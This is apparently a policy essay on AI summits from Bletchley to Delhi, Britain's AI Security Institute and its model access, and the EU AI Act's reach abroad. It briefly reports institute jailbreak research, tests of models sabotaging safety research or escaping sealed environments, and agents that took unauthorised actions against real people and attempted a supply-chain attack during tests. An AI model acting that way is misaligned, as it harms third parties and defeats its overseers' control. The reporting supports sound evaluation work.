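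The International AI Safety Report's effect on governments is harder to find. Delegates at the Paris and Delhi summits had a new edition available but wrote declarations mostly about other subjects. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

### New hosts, new subjects

| Summit | Title | What the main text says about risk | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
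| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders pair safety with innovation and inclusion; ministers describe severe risks, including models that evade human oversight | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Safety is one concern among access, jobs, energy use and market concentration; no warning of catastrophe | About 60 countries, including China and India, but neither the United States nor Britain |
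| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Secure and trusted AI is one of seven themes, mainly as a condition for wide use | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain |

The summits dropped the word "safety" from their title after Bletchley. South Korea gave innovation and inclusion equal rank with safety, but the ministers at its summit were more specific about loss of control than the Bletchley text had been. The main break came in Paris, where the statement praised Bletchley and Seoul for their part in safety cooperation, noted the companies' commitments, and then turned to other subjects. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the delegates that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

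India went further in the same direction. Its summit was about spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. Frontier companies made voluntary commitments there to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, whereas in Seoul they had promised not to build models whose risks they could not control.

The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and Delhi. Most of the added countries have no frontier developer and have more to gain from cheap access to AI than from rules on how companies train it, so a host who wanted their support had reason to focus on something other than safety. Britain's framing had little influence on what later hosts wrote, but governments have kept using its summit format, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

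### Why Britain did not sign in Paris

Britain, now under Keir Starmer's Labour government, refused to sign the Paris statement. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. By this explanation, Britain was defending the Bletchley agenda, which the summit's host had diluted.

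The other explanation is that Britain did not want to stand apart from the United States, which also refused. Vance had attacked European regulation in his speech at the summit, and Starmer wanted good relations with a new president who was threatening tariffs. Downing Street denied that this was the reason. Three days after the summit, the government changed "safety" to "security" in the institute's name, which is consistent with both explanations.

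Britain and the United States both signed the Delhi declaration, although it contained even less about catastrophic risk than the Paris statement, which Britain had refused to sign. This suggests that thin treatment of security was not enough by itself to make Britain refuse in Paris, and that Washington's position was at least part of the reason. The comparison is rough, because the two texts differed in other ways and British officials may have simply decided that a second refusal would look bad.

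Either way, the refusal was damaging for a country that had declared itself a leader. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said the government risked undercutting its hard-won credibility on safe AI. At Bletchley, Sunak had persuaded China to join a text with the United States, but fifteen months later China signed a statement that Britain refused to sign.

### Had British influence already peaked?

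A few days after Bletchley, Gill suggested that the high point of British influence in AI "may already have passed". South Korea and France were taking over the summits, and the voluntary testing arrangements could soon become regulation in the United States and Europe. Britain had little chance of leading a regime that included both the United States, home to most leading AI firms, and China, with its greater economic weight. Being outside the EU's trading bloc would also make it harder for Britain to offer an alternative to European rules. Gill thought Britain should aim for a useful role in international discussions.

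Gill's forecast was right about convening, and the decline came quickly. It was half right about regulation, since Europe went ahead and the United States turned back. But Gill was judging Britain mainly as a host and rule-maker. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) reports that Britain is now gaining influence through its growing community of safety organisations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts institutes like Britain's in ten other countries, but adds that the British institute's access to models is under threat.

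Expertise can give a government a say in international discussions it no longer leads. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute evaluated Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters reported that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said afterwards that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. Kendall had an interest in saying so, but a government that has just learned what a new model can do to its computer networks has a more practical reason to contact Britain than a summit declaration provides.

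### Other places to discuss AI

Governments that disliked Britain's agenda could also turn to other forums. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) describe AI governance as a weak "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. They recommend strengthening the existing institutions, because rivalry between states and disagreement over priorities make anything more ambitious unlikely. In such a system, a host has influence only while governments find its forum more useful than the others.

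Japan's Hiroshima Process has been less visible than the summits but in some ways more persistent. Its text, the G7 code of conduct, stays the same whoever chairs the G7, while each summit host writes a new declaration. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a system through which companies report how they apply the code, and about twenty organisations filed reports in the first round. Japan also set up a "Friends Group" of some fifty countries and regions that support the process. However, China is outside the process, and reporting is voluntary.

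The United Nations has the widest membership, and poorer countries that were not invited to Bletchley have a vote there. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel's work overlaps with Bengio's report, and Cuéllar had hoped that his group would be a first step towards a permanent organisation. But the UN arrived at the idea largely independently. Its secretary-general had appointed an advisory group on AI governance just before Bletchley, and that group proposed the panel in 2024. Chan and Alden fear that new bodies such as the panel could turn out hollow, and the American government has said it rejects "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

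China first proposed a world AI organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, in July 2025. A year later, President Xi Jinping promised in a speech there to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo. The offer is aimed at the countries courted at the Delhi summit. Chan and Alden warn that competing G7-led and China-led regimes could split technical standards and disrupt supply chains. Bletchley's most unusual feature was that both camps attended, and the new organisation gives China less need to join talks hosted by other countries.

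### The G20 presidency

Britain has another chance to host in 2027, when it chairs the G20, whose members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and the EU. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States during the visit. His government was therefore working more closely with Washington on military AI while asking it to accept rules that Trump had just rejected.

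On 30 November Burnham made the plan more specific. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what he wants to call the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
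- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's immediate worry was that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The institute had written to him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript, shows that he told MPs Britain had no monopoly on wisdom, credited Sunak with founding the institute, and borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. Burnham is the third prime minister to take up the subject Sunak chose in 2023, and he is from a different party than Sunak.

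The proposals have changed less than the urgency behind them. Participants at Bletchley had already discussed putting voluntary commitments into law, testing models during training, and presuming models dangerous until developers proved them safe. Burnham's principles are less strict than that last idea. His main additions to the Bletchley Declaration are quick incident reporting and outside checks, possibly by experts embedded in the laboratories. These are more concrete than anything in the Delhi declaration, but governments would still have to agree what counts as an incident, who appoints the experts, and what happens when a company refuses.

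Britain has not settled those questions for itself. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Waiting may help Britain avoid a law that conflicts with a later agreement, but it also means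 that British negotiators will ask other countries for independent checks that no British law requires.

Britain will inherit a G20 whose latest agreed text on AI conflicts with part of what Britain wants. In 2023 G20 leaders endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to AI governance. In September 2026, under the American presidency, G20 ministers backed the Carolina Principles, which oppose creating new AI regulators. China also signed. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* interprets this as tactical, because both superpowers benefit from light rules, and notes that European delegates remained uneasy.

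A more hopeful reading comes from Turobov (2025), whose group analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that the passages on AI governance never use the language of a race or rivalry. This shows members can write about AI together, but it is weaker evidence that they can agree on anything difficult, since diplomats who need every member's consent would remove such language whatever their governments thought.

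There is also little time before leaders meet in Manchester in November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that Burnham will keep to his timetable, given his first four months in office. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists further obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreement inside the British government.

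### With or without the superpowers

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but says that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had urged Britain to advance cooperation among middle powers, meaning influential states that are not superpowers. It said these states increasingly see the need to cooperate. The two projects differ because guardrails on frontier development need both superpowers, whereas a coalition of other countries could share testing staff, buy computing power together or bargain jointly for access without agreement from Trump or Xi.

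Interest in a coalition has grown because American technology now looks less dependable. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says that middle powers are finding access to American technology less stable, or more conditional, than they had hoped. It also says that a British strategy based only on closeness to Washington "looks less sensible with every passing day". Kendall had already named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security in April.

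So far, though, these countries have found it easier to join a US-led arrangement than to build their own. Brookings points to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and models, which has 24 signatories. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the EU followed in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Britain would be asking the same governments to put effort into a second arrangement that could not offer American chips.

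Chatham House (2026) argued in March that the political economy of AI makes global coordination close to impossible for now, and that governments should prepare to use the opening a crisis would create. A cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, which Burnham believes AI tools enabled, came shortly before his November announcement. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. These events have prompted the British government to act, since it already had a safety institute and a presidency that needed an agenda, but they have not yet prompted Washington or Beijing to do so. If a larger crisis does, a government with a finished draft and tested methods of checking models would be in a strong position, much as Britain was in 2023 when it supplied the papers that others amended.

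## What access and influence did the AI Security Institute win for Britain?

The AI Security Institute gave Britain the chance to test the strongest American models before their release, which apparently no other foreign government could do in the spring of 2026. It also gave Britain a leading role in a network of similar bodies abroad. But the access depends on permission from both the developer and the US government. In September 2026 the White House reportedly withheld its permission, and Britain could do little except ask for it.

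### What developers get, and what Britain gets

The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The three companies promised early or priority access to their models that June. Britain had hardly any testers then, so expertise can't explain how it first got access. The prime minister's attention and £100 million for a taskforce probably mattered more, and it helped that DeepMind was already in London.

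The AI Security Institute's expertise may explain why the companies kept the arrangement going. Its *Updates on AISI's work* shows how quickly it hired. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. It now has more than 100 technical researchers.

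Developers get the institute's testing for free. Much of it consists of attacking their safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer a request it should refuse. In February 2026 the institute published an automated way to produce jailbreaks that work on the best-defended systems. Companies would rather learn of such weaknesses from a government tester than from a criminal. The testing has also influenced how a developer protects its models. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had restructured its safeguards because of an attack found by British and American government testers.

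In return, the institute's staff get access that outsiders do not. They examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend. By July 2026 they were also testing the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI agents. This access depends on voluntary agreements, and a company can stop cooperating without penalty. These agreements include a research memorandum signed with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

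Money also helps the institute win access and influence. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 grants for researchers elsewhere to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The grants came from a fund that the institute and its partners had increased to £27 million.

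The main benefit for ministers is early warning. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised Keir Starmer on AI when he was prime minister, so she could tell him directly about a worrying result. A minister who learns in advance that a model can break into computer networks can warn banks and hospitals before attackers have the model.

### Institutes abroad, and a network with a new name

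Ten other countries now have institutes like Britain's. Setting one up is better evidence of British influence than signing a declaration, but Britain can't take credit for all ten. Harris announced the American institute during the Bletchley summit, so the British and American institutes probably developed side by side, and countries that followed had two models to copy.

The institute made its first formal links with the French research institute Inria in February 2024 and with its American counterpart that April. The American agreement was more ambitious, providing for joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models. The two institutes later jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

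By February 2026 that network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It had dropped "safety" from its name, as had the summits and the British and American institutes. The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, since governments that disagree about catastrophic risk can still agree on how to measure what a model can do.

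Renaming the institute changed its work less than it might seem. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change to Parliament in February 2025, he cited Bengio's report and wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute has since published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research or escape from a sealed environment.

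The renamed network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation. Three months earlier, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported Kendall's promise that Britain would publish guidance for the meeting. Britain played a similar role at Bletchley, where it brought the papers that others discussed, but in a technical forum whoever writes the draft also needs to know more than the other participants.

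Australia and Germany both agreed to work with Britain in mid-2026. ADS Group's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* reports that Narayan, the AI minister, signed the Australian agreement in May with an Australian counterpart, Andrew Charlton. It covers best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. A joint statement with Germany followed on 30 June and commits the two governments to collaborate on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. These agreements show demand for British knowledge, although they require little of the partners. Britain also has less to offer than the word "partnership" suggests, because it cannot give German colleagues access to an unreleased American model without the developer's permission.

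### Inspect

In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for testing language models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, the tools the model may use, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the model through the tasks and records each step, so a second team with the same files can repeat the test. The institute later added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for confining AI agents during tests, and a program for searching the records. In June 2026 it began releasing more of the research software behind its own evaluations.

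METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has replaced a testing platform of its own with Inspect, the institute's software. This is stronger evidence of influence than a download would be, because METR gave up a working alternative. The full extent of foreign use is hard to establish, because anyone can take the software without telling the institute.

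Inspect gives Britain a say in how people build and record tests, and it makes British results easier to check. But Britain can't use it as a bargaining chip, because the institute cannot take back software it has already given away. People who share the tool can also still disagree about which dangers to test for and what score should stop a release.

### April: the Mythos preview

Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release and gave a preview to a limited group. The British institute was the only body outside the United States to receive the model for a safety assessment, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The institute published an evaluation within a week.

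The hardest part of the test was a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Kendall said other governments wanted to know more. They had reason to, since the alternatives were Anthropic's own claims and American assessments that might be classified.

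Canada and Australia share intelligence with the United States as closely as Britain does, and Canada has had an institute since 2024, yet neither country appears to have received the preview. So neither an alliance with Washington nor an institute was enough to secure it. Britain differed from both in having a large technical staff with two years' experience of testing these companies' models, and a relationship that began before the institute did.

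Britain's advantage was already starting to shrink. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, so a finding that had alarmed governments in April was no longer unique by early May. British testers had been useful to Washington partly because it had too few of its own, but the United States was now expanding its testing. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump ordered agencies including the National Security Agency to build a classified process for assessing advanced models within 60 days, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

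### June: Washington turns off two models

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its most capable models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited a reported jailbreak that involved asking a model to find flaws in a program's code. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same and that defenders did it routinely. It could not quickly tell users apart by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

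Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. An unnamed source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. No official refusal is public, but no British exemption followed. The United States lifted the controls on Fable 5 for everyone in July.

Being trusted to test American models did not protect Britain as a customer. The institute's main privilege was seeing models early. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release. The order instead affected customers, and British hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable 5 into their work suddenly lost it.

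The episode also shifted decisions about who gets access to new models from AI developers to the US government. By July, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Until then, Britain had needed to persuade only the developers to give it access.

Even so, the two governments' testers kept working together. In late July the institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Cooperation was easier in this case because both governments wanted to know what a Chinese company could do, and neither had to share an American company's product to find out.

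### September: "Because they're American companies"

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September, without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time anyone had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, soon questioned Burnham about it in the House of Commons.

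The government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson said the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which suggests that no general ban was in force at the start of the month. Anthropic may have had more reason to be careful than OpenAI did. Mythos was the more restricted product, Anthropic had already received one order from the Commerce Department, and Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had publicly attacked the company.

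On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to the models launched that week.

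A senior American official told Politico that the White House had made the request "because they're American companies", and that it had treated every earlier frontier model the same way. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official's account is consistent with the institute's earlier access only if American agencies had already finished with models such as GPT-6 Astra when the British received them. If so, the request meant that Britain would get models after the United States. Later access can be of very little use for pre-deployment testing, because a developer that is ready to launch may not wait for another government.

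Critics could also point to problems in the institute's own testing. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests, and it later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. By October it had tightened the security of its tests. None of the American officials quoted in the press cited these incidents as a reason for the request, but a government deciding whether to share a dangerous model would want to know how safely the recipient would handle it.

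### October: a reversal with one source

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Other accounts soon described these events in stronger terms, as a "ban" and a "U-turn".

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute before launch | Strong. The Financial Times reported it, Anthropic's announcement limited the model to American organisations, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. |
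| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first | Good. Politico quoted an unnamed senior official who defended the policy, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. |
| That request is why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Plausible. Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government, but has not explained its decision. |
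| The White House dropped the request in October | Thin. Other outlets repeated the Telegraph. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. |
| British lobbying brought this about | Thinner still. It comes from the Telegraph's account alone. |

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes Narayan's work behind the scenes, and his lobbying may well have contributed to the reversal. But a British prime minister had lobbied the same White House in June and failed, so something besides British effort had probably changed.

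The reversal may have come because American officials, who had asked for a delay, had finished testing the September models. Or the mood in Washington may have changed. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interprets the reversal as part of a softer stance on international safety work. Under either explanation, Britain's access depends on what suits the United States. If Narayan's lobbying was decisive, Britain has some ability to win access back.

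A published British test of a new American model before its launch would be the best confirmation that access had resumed. The institute posted none in the rest of October, but two weeks is too short a period to conclude much from that.

### What ENISA got

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lacked the AI Security Institute's history with the laboratories. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, about three months after Washington's order interrupted access to the model. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, Bloomberg reported.

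The British institute's relationship with Anthropic gave it a head start of several months on Mythos 5. That is a long time in hacking tests, because defenders want to find weak points before attackers have a comparable tool. The relationship brought no such advantage with Mythos 5.1, at least at launch. The institute was well staffed and had tested Anthropic's models for years, but it was left without the new model, as was an agency that had only just gained access to Anthropic's models.

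The comparison doesn't show whether the EU's law helped. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, but those powers belong to the Commission, and ENISA got access by negotiating. Anthropic may have been more willing to talk because it knew the Commission could act, though no one involved has said so.

### Was the access bound to shrink?

Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He thinks any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that need early access to American models can look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology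 from abroad.

McBride's argument explains most of the year's events well, including why a closer ally got no exemption in June, but it explains October less well. If the United States guards its lead ever more tightly, it should not have relaxed the request within three weeks. He could reply that a privilege Washington can suspend and restore as it likes is already much weaker than it was. His forecast also covers two years, so one reversal can't refute it.

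Extending the earlier numerical example gives him some support. In that example, a leader gained from its safety work only if its chance of getting access was above 80%. Suppose a developer agrees 90% of the time, and Washington independently does the same. Both then agree 81% of the time, just above the threshold. The figures are invented, but they show how adding a second veto can remove most of a seemingly comfortable margin.

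Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety than about Britain's position. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, delays in the institute's access to models also hurt Americans, because British testers might have found a flaw that CAISI missed. That gives Washington a selfish reason to keep sharing, though a weaker one as CAISI grows, so McBride and Brundage could both be right.

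Britain's access has no legal basis, so it could easily be made conditional on unrelated demands. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer who does not speak for any government, suggested that Britain might see American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to Britain's rules on online speech.

### Would legal powers have secured more?

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, drew a different lesson from September, writing that an institute that relies on laboratories to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Joyce Hakmeh told PoliticsHome in the spring that expecting developers to police their own products "can only go so far". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that the dangers behind Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules were hypothetical at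 the time, and that Mythos has made them real.

The government has moved slowly towards this view. In October 2025 a peer asked whether it would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the institute's research and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan has since said that Britain would consider a law to force testing before deployment if it seemed the right way to protect the public. In the same interview, which IT Pro's *Reports* covers, he called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it, so he has some reason not to put that access at risk.

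How much a law would have helped depends on what kept Anthropic from sharing Mythos 5.1. If the company had simply preferred not to, a legal duty to submit its models in London would have been the obvious remedy. Such a duty might also have helped against the White House's request, which as far as anyone has reported was not a legal order, because Anthropic could have replied that it was not free to agree.

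A British law would do much less against a formal American order like June's. The company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the other's market, and most would give up Britain before the United States. A law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The EU has a similar problem, since the AI Act's duties on model developers begin when a model reaches the European market. Britain would have more power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and much of its staff in London.

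Compulsion could also reduce what the institute sees. Companies currently show it things that a statute might not cover, such as their internal monitoring systems, and once the law set a minimum, their lawyers might advise them to hand over only that. But cooperation on the companies' terms also has limits. When Burnham appeared before MPs on 30 November, Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe, as the transcript from Byrne shows. A sensible law might therefore guarantee basic access and leave the deeper work voluntary. It would strengthen Britain's position with the companies but do little about Washington.

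### The letter of 29 November

The institute's influence is clearest inside the British government. On 29 November its directors wrote to Burnham with their concerns (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. They said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though they were highly uncertain how far it would go. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

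Burnham published the letter and used it to support his proposals for the G20. He called the institute "a global asset" and said that leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. If they did, the companies still thought Britain worth talking to two months after the dispute over their models. But this is Burnham's account, and he was arguing for British leadership at the time.

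The letter also points to a weakness in the access that Britain spent the autumn trying to recover. A company that uses a new model to build the next one does so before releasing either. Testers who receive a model shortly before its launch learn what customers will get, but they may find out months late how the company has been using it. To give other governments a first-hand view of that use, the institute would need people inside the laboratories much earlier, and both the companies and Washington would have to agree.

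## Do companies outside Europe follow the AI Act?

Foreign companies that sell AI in Europe have started to follow the parts of the AI Act that already apply to them, but there is little evidence that they follow it elsewhere. Most of the big American developers have signed a European code that helps them comply, and they probably sell the same tested models worldwide. But in a study of almost 3,000 companies, only about 3% were based outside the EU and cited the Act as a reference for governing their AI, and many of those may be legally required to follow it.

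The AI Act also binds foreign providers that sell in the EU, as *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) points out. An American company must therefore document its hiring software to sell it in France. The Act does not require the company to change the version it sells at home, so a job applicant in Ohio gains nothing unless the company does so voluntarily. Only that voluntary change counts as a Brussels effect.

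### One product or two versions

In their 2022 forecast, Siegmann and Anderljung start with two decisions a multinational company faces when the EU adopts a stricter rule. The company first decides whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for the rest of the world. The rule spreads beyond Europe only if the company stays and sells the compliant product everywhere.

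By the second decision, the company has already committed itself to the one-off cost of complying in Europe, so that cost no longer affects the choice. A single product is the better option when it earns more outside Europe than a separate version would:

*Rₑ − Vₑ > Rₙ − Vₙ − F − D*

On the left, *Rₑ* is the revenue outside Europe from the compliant product, and *Vₑ* is the part of the compliance cost that grows with sales. On the right, *Rₙ* and *Vₙ* are the same quantities for the non-compliant version, *F* is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules, and *D* is the cost of building and maintaining two products. *F* does not appear on the left because Siegmann and Anderljung assume, for simplicity, that a product that meets the EU's rules also meets other countries' rules.

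Suppose a firm has spent €10 million developing a hiring tool. The European Commission estimated that the rules for high-risk systems would add 6–10% to development costs. At the midpoint of 8%, the firm would pay €800,000 to comply. It expects to earn €3 million in Europe, so it stays. Applying the European rules to its other customers would cost €400,000 for extra staff to monitor and oversee the tool, and €200,000 in lost sales because some buyers find it slower. The firm compares that €600,000 with the cost of a separate version for those customers. All the figures except the Commission's estimate are invented, and the example assumes that complying with other countries' rules costs nothing.

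| Situation | Cost of one product | Cost of two versions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm must train a second model | €600,000 | €1,500,000 | One product |
| The firm can switch a feature off outside Europe | €600,000 | €100,000 | Two versions |
| The same, but compliance brings €400,000 in extra sales abroad instead of losing any | €0 | €100,000 | One product |

Whether a company applies the Act's rules outside Europe depends mostly on how early in development it would have to split its product into two versions, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "forking". A rule that affects the training data may require two models, which few firms want to pay for, but a second version costs almost nothing if the rule affects only the screen a customer sees. For example, after a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and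 left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Companies may therefore follow some of the law's requirements worldwide and others only in Europe. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year. A company that already has one can use it in other countries fairly cheaply. Human oversight may cost more to extend, because a company with more customers may need more people to check its AI system's decisions.

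A strict rule can discourage companies from applying it outside Europe. The draft Act required the data used to develop high-risk systems to take account of where people would use those systems. If regulators read this as a demand for European training data, companies would have to build a separate model for Europe and would have less reason to sell that model elsewhere.

### What the forecasters expected

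Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the Commission's 2021 draft.

| Part of the draft Act | Did they expect it to spread? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and similar products | Yes | Manufacturers tend to make one product for the world, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| General-purpose models | For some | Retraining is expensive, but the draft did not yet regulate these models |
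| Tools for hiring and managing workers | Possibly | Worldwide platforms are hard to divide, but employers in different countries may want different models |
| Credit scoring, policing and public services | Probably not | These markets are mostly national |
| Notices on chatbots and deepfakes | Weakly | A company can easily show them only to Europeans |
| Bans | Probably not | A company can simply leave the product out of Europe |

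They thought the duties on high-risk systems most likely to spread were documentation, risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. The EU's data protection law was an encouraging precedent. One study they cite found that 58% of popular websites let American users both delete their data and take it elsewhere, two rights that the European law guarantees. But California had passed a law with similar rights by then, so the European law may not be the only cause.

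A Brookings forecast from the same year was more sceptical overall but expected companies to adopt notices worldwide, at least on websites, telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. Brookings reasoned that a notice is so cheap that no company would build a separate chatbot for European visitors. Siegmann and Anderljung agreed about the price but noted that a website can detect where visitors are and show the notice only to those in Europe. Whether companies show it elsewhere then depends on whether customers outside Europe like being told, which neither forecast could establish.

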